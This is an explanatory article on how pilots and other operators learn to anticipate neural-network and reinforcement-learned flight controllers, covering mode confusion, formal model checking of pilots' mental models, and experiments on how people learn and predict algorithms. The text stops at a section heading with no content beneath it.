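# How pilots and other operators learn to anticipate neural-network and reinforcement-learned controllers

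## What a learned controller is and what it means to anticipate one

An aircraft's automatic flight system turns measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading into commands to the control surfaces and engines, or into instructions that a pilot carries out by hand. In a conventional system, engineers write the rules and divide them into named states, and pilots learn in training what each state does. In a learned controller, a training procedure produces the rule, usually as a neural network, and nobody writes it down in a form pilots could study. The people who supervise such systems (pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers) still need to anticipate what the system will do next, early enough to notice when something is wrong.

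### Modes and mode confusion

A mode is a named state in which an automated system follows one fixed rule. For example, a pilot climbing to 8,000 feet with a Garmin autopilot sets 8,000 feet as the selected altitude and chooses a climb mode that holds a constant airspeed. Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026) explains that this choice also arms a second mode, altitude capture, which will take over later. The letters ALTS appear in white to show that it is armed. The autopilot then changes modes twice without further input from the pilot. Near 8,000 feet, altitude capture becomes active and starts to level the aircraft off. The letters turn green and flash for up to ten seconds, and altitude hold becomes the armed mode. Fifty feet from the selected altitude, the autopilot switches to altitude hold, with another ten seconds of green flashing.

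The display therefore shows both what the system is doing (the active mode) and what it will do (the armed mode), as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes them in *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers. The underlying regulation, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires an indication of the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes. Even altitude capture, which lasts only a few seconds, needs its own label because a pilot's action can have a different effect during it. On the Garmin system, turning the altitude knob during capture returns the autopilot to a mode that only holds the nose at its current pitch. Turning the knob slightly earlier, while capture is still armed, changes the target altitude and leaves the climb mode active.

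*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) draws on earlier research to describe two forms of mode confusion. In the first, the crew believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one. A Boeing 737 captain reported that in 2007 the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading, and the roll mode changed from following the selected heading to following the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In the second form, the crew know the mode but misunderstand what it does. Boeing researchers found, for example, that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. Mode logic is at least explicit enough for formal methods to search it for potential sources of such confusion.

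Pilots have many modes to learn. Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, quoted by Rosenkrans, wrote in 2004 that a typical transport aircraft may have approximately 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. The number varies with the aircraft and probably with what counts as a separate mode. *Safety in avionics it ought to be in pictures* (Aviation Today, 2000) listed 11 autothrust, 17 vertical, 10 lateral and 3 combined modes for the Airbus A320, or 41 in all. Boeing's research indicated that pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 per cent of the mode changes that the display highlights. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Each change was annunciated normally, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

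Pilots cannot always predict conventional cockpit automation either. Mumaw, by then at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote in 2021 that mode confusion was still contributing to safety events because manufacturers avoid new interfaces, which raise training costs and certification risk. Mumaw proposed a supplementary display to answer two questions: "What's it doing now? What will it do next?" Operators of a learned controller need answers to the same questions, but the controller may have no mode to display.

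### Policies, neural networks and reinforcement learning

A policy is the function π that a controller uses to turn the situation it observes, *x*, into an action, π(*x*). The situation is a list of numbers such as altitude, vertical speed and the distance to another aircraft. Every controller has a policy, including the Garmin autopilot. Modes divide the policy into pieces, each with a name and a one-line description. In altitude hold, for example, pilots cannot forecast the small, continuous elevator movements, but they know that the movements will keep the aircraft at a constant altitude.

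A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, or weights. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple non-linear step (a common one replaces anything negative with zero), and repeats the process on the results. A small network with ten inputs, two layers of fifty units and one output, such as a commanded vertical speed, has 3,151 adjustable numbers. Anyone with access can print them out, but none of them stands for "level off at 8,000 feet". The output shifts gradually as the inputs shift, so there is no boundary at which a display could flash green.

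Reinforcement learning is one way of setting the weights. (Copying recorded human actions is another.) The designer writes a reward, a score for each moment: perhaps minus 1,000 for coming too close to another aircraft and minus 1 for every change of course. The network then flies a simulator, at first more or less at random, and after each batch of flights an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to a higher total become more likely. The target is the policy with the highest expected value of

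*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, point out that training maximises the cumulative reward over an episode and does not directly optimise the next action, so an action can look pointless to an observer until its payoff arrives. Their experiment also shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on the reward. They trained separate agents (policies acting in an environment) on the video game Ms. Pacman. One received a point for each dot eaten. Another lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, so its best available result was to lose a life quickly. An observer who assumed that both agents were pursuing the game's usual goal would predict the first fairly well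 and the second very badly.

### Learned, adaptive, tabulated and discrete

Several kinds of system get lumped together as "AI controllers", and they make different demands on the person watching.

The weights of a fixed learned policy stop changing when training ends. Unless the designer has left some randomness in, the same *x* gives the same action on the first flight and the thousandth, so what a pilot learns about the policy stays true until someone installs a new version.

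An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in flight as the aircraft's behaviour changes, for instance after damage to a wing. It need not contain a neural network. Its action depends on *x* and on everything earlier in the flight that has changed its parameters, so responses that a pilot learned in a healthy aircraft may no longer hold ten minutes later. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic, and calls for separate methods of safety assurance for each. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the FAA's concern that a learning system may adapt in a way that makes it perform worse.

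A table computed by optimisation involves no training. Engineers write down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and divide the possible situations into a fine grid. A computer then works backwards in time to find the action with the lowest expected penalty at each grid point. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses tables of this sort. Engineers can look up any single entry, which makes a table easier to check than a network. This helps pilots little, because millions of entries are no easier to reduce to a rule than 3,151 weights.

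Learned systems with discrete outputs are the most likely to mislead. A network may choose from a short list such as "climb", "descend" and "level off", which makes its display look much like a mode annunciator. But unlike "altitude hold", which names a rule that stays in force, "climb" names only the present output. The conditions for switching from "climb" to "level off" remain hidden in the network's weights. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that compute a score for every available action at once. If such a system takes the action with the highest score, and "climb" has 0.51 against 0.49 for "level off", a shift in the other aircraft's position too small for the pilot to see can change the output to "level off".

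### The mental model as a function

Let *m*(*x*) be the action that the operator expects the controller to take in situation *x*. The function *m* is the part of the operator's mental model that matters here, and anticipation succeeds to the extent that *m*(*x*) matches π(*x*). Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a test in which a person receives a situation and an explanation of the policy, then predicts which action the policy will choose.

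This definition doesn't require *m* to resemble π internally. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) notes that people work the controls of a refrigerator without knowing the thermodynamics, and that most people could probably predict whether a large language model will class a given post as political, even though the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. In the paper's experiment, 1,250 participants predicted how algorithms would rank social media posts. They were most accurate when the algorithm tracked a single familiar concept and applied it as they would, and close to chance when any of those conditions failed. A policy can therefore be predictable even if its internal workings are illegible. This may not carry over to flight, because reinforcement learning doesn't require a controller to track a concept that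 pilots already have.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also write the mental model as a function, but its output is true or false, according to whether the person trusts the AI to be right on that input. Someone can know when to distrust a controller without being able to predict what it will do. For example, a pilot might know that a collision-avoidance network does badly in steep descents, and override it there, with no idea which advisory it was about to give. Their notation is still useful because the function takes *x*′, the features available to the person, which may not be the ones the machine uses. If two situations look identical from the cockpit but differ in the controller's inputs, and the controller acts differently in them, no mental model built on *x*′ alone can be right about both.

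When the action is a continuous quantity, a prediction almost never matches it exactly, so the sensible measure is the distance |*m*(*x*) − π(*x*)|. Exact matches can also be a poor measure when there are many discrete actions. Koujalgi and colleagues asked 86 people to predict an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares, where a random guess has at most a 1 in 36 chance of being right. They argue that marking such predictions only right or wrong can hide real differences between groups. They instead give partial credit based on the agent's own scores for the moves, so predicting its second choice earns more than predicting its thirtieth.

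### Average error and worst-case error

The average error of a mental model is the sum of *p*(*x*)·|*m*(*x*) − π(*x*)| over all situations, where *p*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs. The worst-case error is the largest value of |*m*(*x*) − π(*x*)| in the conditions the system was designed for. One mental model can have a lower average error than another but a higher worst-case error.

Suppose a learned controller commands vertical speed and a pilot forecasts the command in 1,000 situations. In 990 of them the forecast is off by 50 feet per minute, which hardly matters. In the other ten, all encounters with an aircraft that turns late, the pilot expects a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the controller commands a descent at 1,500, an error of 3,000. The average error is (990 × 50 + 10 × 3,000) / 1,000 = 79.5 feet per minute. A second pilot whose forecast is always off by 200 feet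 per minute has a much larger average error but a safer mental model.

Small tests will tend to miss this. If an experimenter draws 50 of the 1,000 situations at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten bad ones is among them, in which case the first pilot looks excellent. A plain average also ignores how serious mistakes are. Bansal and colleagues accounted for this by paying participants 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and deducting 16 for accepting a wrong one. Accepting every recommendation therefore earned money only if the system was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In a cockpit, the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation would be far greater relative to the benefit of accepting a correct one.

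### What studies measure

Few studies of operators compare *m*(*x*) with π(*x*). Many measure something related, and the difference is easy to miss because "understanding" is used for most of these measures.

Conceptual understanding is what a person can explain about the system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, mentions tests of knowledge, exercises such as drawing a diagram of how the system works, and prediction. A pilot could pass the first two, correctly explaining that the controller balances collision risk against unnecessary manoeuvres, yet be unable to predict whether it will climb or descend in the next ten seconds.

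Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Compliance is whether the pilot follows the advisory. Neither requires the pilot to predict the advisory. A pilot can promptly obey every "climb" and still be surprised by each one, or can predict an advisory perfectly and reject it. Measures of attention, such as eye tracking or whether someone detects a change on the display, record whether the pilot took in the information. Boeing's figure of 30 to 40 per cent measures attention, because it concerns changes that pilots failed to notice after they happened. It doesn't show how many of the changes the pilots would have predicted.

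Self-ratings are the weakest substitute. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system, but this feeling is a poor guide to whether they do. Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing, with the help of four kinds of explanation. Average accuracy ranged from 22.5 to 53.0 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. A study by Chromik and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025), found that people rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental model.

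The only direct way to measure anticipation is to ask the pilot what the controller will do, then compare the answer with what it does. One could fairly object that anticipation may be the wrong thing to measure. Buçinca and colleagues, also cited by Shymanski et al., found that performance on mental-model tests does not predict well how effective explanations are for a human and an AI working together, and they recommend measuring the team's results. That is good advice for choosing an explanation tool, but the team's results don't show whether the pilot knows what is coming, since a team can do well because the controller is good and the pilot leaves it alone.

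Gyevnar and Towers note that prediction scores also have a weakness, because the next action may be easy to guess. If a collision-avoidance network issues no advisory in 95 situations out of 100, a person who always answers "no advisory" scores 95 per cent without knowing anything about when the network issues one.

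## Formal analysis: are continuous policies harder to anticipate than modes?

An experimenter can ask a pilot for only a few dozen predictions. If the controller has modes, researchers can check far more by writing down the pilot's mental model and having a program compare it with the autopilot in every situation the two can reach. This method needs a finite list of states, which a neural network does not provide. But much of what researchers have learned from it about how pilots form wrong expectations also applies to continuous controllers.

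### Running the autopilot and the mental model side by side

A finite-state machine is a list of states and the events that move a system from one state to another. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as machines of this kind. A model checker, which is a program that tries every possible sequence of events, then looks for one after which the two no longer match.

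Rushby's test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew, flying with the MD-88 autopilot, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected 5,000, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he or she switched to a climb mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically began to level the aircraft off. It entered a pitch mode labelled ALT CAP, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into a plain climb, with nothing armed to stop it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, as the aircraft went through its assigned altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

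The analysis takes five steps:

1. Describe the autopilot with as few variables as possible. Two are enough here: the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed. The exact altitude drops out.
2. Write a rule for each event. Four events are pilot actions: selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, and pressing the capture button. The other two are getting near the selected altitude and arriving at it. The rule for "near" is that if capture is armed, the pitch mode changes to altitude capture and capture disarms.
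3. Write the mental model as another machine. Rushby supposes a pilot who thinks of capture as simply on or off. The button switches it, arrival at the selected altitude turns it off, and nothing else affects it.
4. Define agreement. The pilot's "on" should coincide with an autopilot that is going to level off, which means that either capture is armed or the pitch mode is altitude capture.
5. Apply the rules in every possible order and check for agreement each time.

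Rushby used Murφ, a program from Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds it returned a sequence of three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. After these events, capture is on in the mental model but off in the autopilot, which is what happened to the MD-88 crew.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. With that repair in the model, Murφ found a new disagreement that the manual analysis had not reported. Selecting altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, but the pilot would still think it was armed. After Rushby repaired that, Murφ found another disagreement, in which pressing the capture button during the level-off disarmed capture but the aircraft kept levelling off. After one more change, the search found no errors in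 any of the 7 reachable states.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flips the pilot's belief about capture at arbitrary moments. Disagreements between the pilot's belief and the system's actual state then appeared everywhere. Rushby next added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. With that change, no disagreements remained just after a pilot action, which is when they matter.

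This shows that a particular mental model would fail, but it doesn't show that any pilot holds that model. Rushby chose one that seemed plausible, and wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The method also leaves out lapses of attention, because it assumes that even the forgetful pilot always looks at the light.

### How experience removes conditions

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, offers a theory of which mental models pilots end up with. Javaux wrote out the 44 rules for entering and leaving four vertical modes of the Boeing 737. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so Javaux also had to consult a maintenance manual, instructors and a simulator. In the theory, two processes simplify these rules in a pilot's memory.

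In frequential simplification, pilots drop a condition that almost always holds. Pressing the altitude hold switch engages altitude hold as long as the autopilot is not following the glideslope down to a runway. This condition is met on nearly every press, so pilots remember only that the switch engages the mode. When air traffic control asks a pilot to level off late in an approach, the pilot presses the switch repeatedly with no result.

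In inferential simplification, pilots assume that an unfamiliar rule follows the same pattern as familiar ones. Several climbing modes switch to altitude capture as the aircraft nears its selected altitude. The go-around mode, used after an abandoned landing, does this only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabiliser trim is suitable. Both conditions usually hold, and go-arounds are rare, so some pilots assume that this mode always switches too. If the selected altitude was too close when the go-around began, the aircraft climbs through it.

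Javaux called these results preliminary, and he estimated how often each condition holds by interviewing instructors rather than counting. But neither process depends on modes. A pilot who supervises a learned controller will see some situations on every flight and others never, and should forget the rare conditions in the same way.

Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined this theory with model checking and applied both to the Airbus A320. In the original design, an aircraft that exceeded its speed limit while descending at a commanded rate switched to an "open" mode, which heads for the selected altitude. That altitude is normally below a descending aircraft, but late in an approach crews select the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, which can be above them. If they then extended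 the flaps too early, the speed limit fell below the aircraft's actual speed, the mode changed, and the aircraft began to climb. This happened several times in airline service. The model checker Murφ found the sequence in a model with only about ten rules. A simplified mental model that omitted the rare transition diverged from the autopilot at the same point.

Expert judgement did less well. Javaux had asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to rate how important it was for pilots to know each condition in 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. They agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. Experts, too, seem to overlook rare conditions when they decide which ones pilots can safely ignore. The seven worked from incidents they could remember, and Crow and colleagues report that this approach missed the unexpected climb.

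### How small a mental model can be

A pilot whose mental model leaves out a condition may still know enough for the task. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, judge a mental model by the task it has to support. Suppose that pressing a button takes a machine from state 1 to state 5 by one of several routes. A user who only needs to reach state 5 can ignore the routes, but one who must pass through state 3 has to know which condition selects that route and needs a display that shows whether the condition holds.

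Their formal test runs the machine and the mental model together. The model is adequate if every transition in the machine has a counterpart in the model and no event can lead to two outcomes that look the same to the user but differ in a way that matters for the task. For an autopilot that Degani and colleagues studied in a simulator, the task was to know at all times whether the aircraft would level off at the selected altitude. The manufacturer's training material failed the test. If the pilot selects a new altitude during capture, the outcome depends on whether the new value lies ahead of or behind the altitude at which capture began. No display showed that altitude, and the training material implied that the outcome depended on the aircraft's current altitude.

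In one reported incident, an aircraft was passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when air traffic control cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 during altitude capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet.

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) presents algorithms that automatically find the smallest adequate mental model of a system. With an adequate model, the operator always knows exactly which commands are available and expects at least every observation that can occur. The algorithms could not handle the full version of a NASA autopilot model, so exhaustive analysis can become impractical even when every state has a name.

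### An altitude controller with modes, and one without

An aircraft is climbing towards a target altitude. It has *e* feet left to climb, and its current climb rate is *v* feet per minute.

A conventional controller might have three modes: a climb at 2,000 feet per minute, then capture and hold, as on the Garmin autopilot. In the autopilot Degani and colleagues studied, the condition that starts capture amounts to *e* = *v*²/2*a*, where *e* is the distance to the target altitude, *v* is the climb rate and *a* is the constant deceleration needed to level off in that distance. At 2,000 feet per minute, with *a* at 0.05 g, capture begins about 345 feet below the target. A pilot doesn't need the formula, because the display shows the change of mode.

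Now replace the modes with a network of three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

*h*₁ = max(0, *e*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *e* − 500)
*h*₃ = max(0, *v* − 2*e* − 1,500)

commanded climb rate = 4*h*₁ − 4*h*₂ − *h*₃

The first two units produce a climb of 4 feet per minute for every foot still to go, up to 2,000 feet per minute. The third slows an aircraft that is approaching its target too fast. A pilot who watches many ordinary level-offs from 400 feet below the target might conclude that the commanded climb rate, in feet per minute, is four times the feet to go.

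| Feet to go | Current climb rate (ft/min) | Pilot's forecast (ft/min) | Network's command (ft/min) | Error (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 800 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 800 | −300 | 1,100 |

The error at 800 feet is easy to correct, because anyone who watches a longer climb will see that the command never exceeds 2,000. The error in the last row is worse, because the pilot expects a climb and the network commands a descent. It could happen if a pilot climbs fast by hand and engages the controller just below the target. Watching more ordinary level-offs would not help, because in those the climb rate is always about four times the distance to go, so the pilot can't tell that the network responds to both. The brake is a rare condition of the kind that Javaux found missing from pilots' memories, but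 this pilot never had the chance to learn it.

Modes do not fully solve this problem. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute needs about 777 feet to level off at 0.05 g, so capture should begin that far below the target. If the pilot engages the conventional controller with only 200 feet to go, it enters capture at once, but the aircraft will overshoot by nearly 580 feet. The display correctly shows "capture", but a pilot would be wrong to infer from this that the aircraft will level off at the target.

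Rushby's comparison also works in a modified form. A network of this type divides the possible situations into regions, according to which units are above zero, and within each region its command follows a straight-line formula. This network has four regions during a climb. The gap between a straight-line forecast and the command must be largest at a corner of some region, so a computer can find the worst case by checking the corners. If a pilot has learned the limit of 2,000 but not the brake, the forecast is exactly right over 81 per cent of the range of distances up to 1,000 feet and climb rates up to 3,000 feet per minute. The worst error, 1,500 feet per minute, occurs when the aircraft reaches its target while still climbing at 3,000.

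Degani and Heymann's question also applies here. One rule is enough for a pilot who needs to know only whether the network will command a climb or a descent. Below the target and within that range, the network commands a descent if the climb rate exceeds 1,500 plus six times the feet to go.

A network with two layers of fifty units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰. Most can never occur, but the number that do may still be far too large for a person to learn, and sometimes for a computer to check. Rushby could reduce altitude to "near" and "arrived" because the autopilot's designers had made those the only distinctions that affected its modes. Nobody has chosen such distinctions for a trained network, so if an analyst divides its inputs into coarse blocks, two points in the same block may produce different commands. The alternative is to analyse a simpler imitation, such as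 a decision tree, which will sometimes differ from the network.

### How people learn a continuous function

Psychologists have studied how people learn a continuous rule from examples. According to Schulz (2019), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, the earliest experiments set out to show that people do more than repeat their response to the most similar example they have seen. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to predict the arousal caused by different doses of an unknown substance, with each dose shown as a bar. Each student made 200 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Doses could range from 0 to 100, but training used only those between 30 and 70. The hidden rule was a straight line, an exponential curve or a quadratic curve that rose and then fell.

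By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 on a scale of 250. It was only slightly higher, 3.2, for new doses inside the training range. Outside that range the errors were larger, and students guessed too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. The number of different doses in training (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference.

The students' approach is clearest with the quadratic rule, which peaks at 210 for a dose of 50 and falls to about 2 at doses of 0 and 100. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 extrapolated in both directions, and their forecasts averaged 62.6 at the lowest test dose and 81.0 at the highest. A straight line continuing the curve from either edge of the training range would reach 77. Most students had, in effect, learned the curve within the training range and extended it in a straight line. Some followed the true curve closely, five extrapolated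 only towards low doses, and two did not extrapolate at all. All of them would have looked competent in a test confined to the training range.

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) explains this preference as a set of prior expectations. Its most comprehensive statistical model starts by weighting rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and other smooth curves in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, and revises those weights as examples arrive. The paper also reviews an experiment in which each person's answers became the next person's training examples. Whatever rule the chain began with, the answers tended to drift towards a rising straight line. If pilots pass on a rule of thumb about a learned controller, it might well drift in the same way.

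People can learn more complicated shapes. In a 2017 experiment by Schulz and others, people preferred to continue a curve in a way that combined simple parts such as lines and regular waves. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) based a test of machine-learning models on this experiment and found a similar but weaker bias in the models. A trained controller may therefore extend its rule into unfamiliar conditions in a way that the person watching it would not expect.

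Pilots also already have expectations about how autopilots behave. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, found that people relied on their prior beliefs when they extrapolated, even after learning the training examples very well. A pilot could therefore predict a learned controller accurately in routine flight but expect it to behave like a conventional autopilot in unusual conditions.

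These are simple laboratory tasks, mostly with one input, one output and no time pressure. A pilot follows several inputs at once, which should make the unseen parts of the rule harder to guess. But a pilot's knowledge of flight can rule out absurd forecasts, such as a climb of 12,000 feet per minute with 3,000 feet to go.

### Smoothness against names

None of these experiments gave people the same task with a modal controller and with a continuous one. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) reports the closest test, a small one, and proposes predictability as a measure of automation design. In the test, 22 graduate students predicted what a pocket calculator would display after four keystrokes. Eleven used an ordinary calculator, which fills in missing numbers based on what the user probably meant. The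 others used a type that requires a strict order of entry and never fills in numbers. Average accuracy was 80.7 per cent for the ordinary calculator and 89.8 per cent for the strict one. The students chose the type they knew best, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores on a standard mathematics test did not differ. The result supports consistent rules over helpful exceptions, but it doesn't compare modes with continuous control because both calculators are discrete.

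The argument for smoothness is that it removes the kind of abrupt change that caught out the MD-88 captain. Turning the wheel had one effect before ALT CAP engaged and a completely different one a tenth of a second later. The three-unit network has no such abrupt change. With 200 feet to go, the brake begins to act when the climb rate passes 1,900 feet per minute, and at 1,910 it has reduced the command by only 10. What the pilot has learned about one situation stays nearly true in neighbouring ones, and a wrong forecast goes wrong gradually, perhaps slowly enough for the pilot to notice. This benefit depends on how steep the network's function is, because training can produce a continuous function that changes so sharply between neighbouring situations that a pilot experiences it as a jump.

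One advantage of modes is that people can refer to them by name. Instructors can teach "capture", displays can show it, and incident reports can mention it. Labels also seem to help people keep different rules apart. Lucas and colleagues describe a study in which fire fighters learned two distinct relationships between wind, slope and the spread of a fire, depending on whether it was labelled an ordinary forest fire or a "back burn" lit to limit later damage. But pilots miss many of the mode changes shown on their displays, and a mode's name doesn't specify quantities such as how far below the target altitude capture begins. A pilot who has seen capture begin 86 feet below the target at 1,000 feet per minute, and 345 feet below at 2,000, might extrapolate linearly and expect about 860 feet at 4,000, but the formula gives 1,381.

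On balance, modes are easier to anticipate, mainly because their problems are easier to repair. When Rushby's search finds a disagreement, it returns a short sequence of named events, and a designer can change the logic, add a light or rewrite the manual. The same search on a large network returns a list of numbers describing one bad situation, without showing how many others are like it. In a network as small as the one above, a designer could still add a light, such as a "fast approach" sign that comes on whenever the third unit is active, which would in effect give the network a mode. But in a large network, no single unit is likely to correspond to anything a pilot would recognise.

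## Experiments in which people learn by watching or controlling

Most operators will learn what to expect from a controller by watching it work or by doing the same job by hand, not by analysing its weights. Several experiments test how well people learn in these ways, but only some required participants to make predictions, and none used a learned flight controller.

### Predicting an algorithm from examples

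In the largest experiment, by Popowski and colleagues, 1,250 people predicted how algorithms would rank political posts. Each person was assigned one of 25 algorithms and got no description of it. They first spent at least a minute studying a feed with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. They then answered ten practice questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each answer. The test was 30 more questions of the same kind without feedback.

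The researchers were testing a theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its concept comes readily to mind in that setting, as the number of likes does but the proportion of commas does not. It is compact if a person can hold it as a single idea, as with "newest first" but not "likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views". It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A classifier that often misrates how caring a post is fails this criterion, as does any ranking with random noise added.

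The three criteria do not include simplicity. Of the five algorithms that met all three, two used a single displayed number (likes or posting time) and three used language models to rate toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. Participants predicted these five with an average accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was at least 79.6 per cent for each of the five and at most 61.6 per cent for each of the twenty. Meeting only one or two criteria did not reliably improve accuracy.

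Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Two researchers compared each participant's description of the algorithm with the real one, and only 133 descriptions matched strongly or completely. Of these, 125 came from the roughly 250 people who had one of the five predictable algorithms. That is about half of that group, although Popowski and colleagues give the share as 61 per cent. People whose description matched completely predicted 97.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong.

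Some people did well with the wrong rule. Many of those whose algorithm ranked posts by likes thought that retweets or views also counted, but this didn't lower their scores, because all three measures put these posts in the same order. One participant put the shorter post on top and was right 87 per cent of the time, though the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In all, 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with their algorithm.

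These lucky scores are a problem for the "only if" half of the theory. In an earlier version of the study, participants predicted a ratio of likes to views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. They traced the result to correlations of this kind, showed that accuracy fell when they chose posts without such correlations, and left that algorithm out of the final study. The explanation is convincing, but it means that people can predict an algorithm that fails a criterion if it happens to correlate with something familiar.

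The "if" half is close to true by definition, because someone who has the right concept in mind and applies it just as the algorithm does can hardly predict wrongly. The results on how often people fail to find the concept, and what they assume instead, are more informative. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other engagement figures, 44 per cent believed it used them.

### The three criteria in the cockpit

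Ranking posts differs from flight control because the rank of one post has no effect on the next, while a flight controller's action changes the situation it has to respond to a second later. Participants also chose between only two answers, while a pilot has to forecast a quantity, or which of several actions the controller will take and when. Every test pair was also easy in one respect, because one post came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth.

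The three-unit altitude network described earlier shows how much this last point matters. Suppose the pilot who has learned its limit of 2,000 feet per minute but not its brake is asked which of two situations will produce the higher command. The situations are drawn evenly from distances up to 1,000 feet and climb rates up to 3,000 feet per minute, and each pair has one from the top eighth, ranked by command, and one from the bottom eighth. In the top eighth the command is always 2,000, the limit the pilot has learned. In the bottom eighth it is below about 300, and the pilot never forecasts more than 1,200. The pilot would therefore score 100 per cent, despite forecasts that can be wrong by 1,500 feet per minute.

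Of the criteria, pilots are probably best placed to meet availability. They already think in terms of closing speed, glide path and distance to go, so they would have a good chance of noticing if a controller tracked one of these. But a learned controller may also use inputs that the cockpit doesn't display, and these fail the criterion even if pilots are familiar with them. Pilots are also likely to have their own equivalent of "it must be the likes". A pilot who has spent years with conventional autopilots may well look for modes in a controller that has none.

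Compactness is harder to satisfy. A reward that penalises both near collisions and changes of course contains two familiar ideas, but the controller's behaviour depends on how it trades one against the other. Participants struggled most here. The great majority of those who believed that several features mattered listed them without saying how they combined, which made their theories hard to use or disprove. Expertise helps somewhat, because experts treat as one idea what a beginner sees as several. An airline pilot, for example, thinks of a "stabilised approach" as a single concept, although it covers speed, descent rate, flap setting and more.

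Before anyone flies with the system, a designer can measure alignment by asking pilots what they would do in a set of situations and counting how often the policy does the same. Participants in the experiment tolerated a lot of misalignment, and regularly kept a wrong mental model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. That level of accuracy does little harm when someone is browsing social media, but it would be too low for a cockpit.

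The criteria are also hard to apply to a whole controller, because Popowski and colleagues class each algorithm as either meeting a criterion or failing it. A flight policy can meet all three criteria on every routine flight but fail them in a steep descent or a late turn. Success in the routine cases could then give a pilot misplaced confidence.

### Controlling against monitoring

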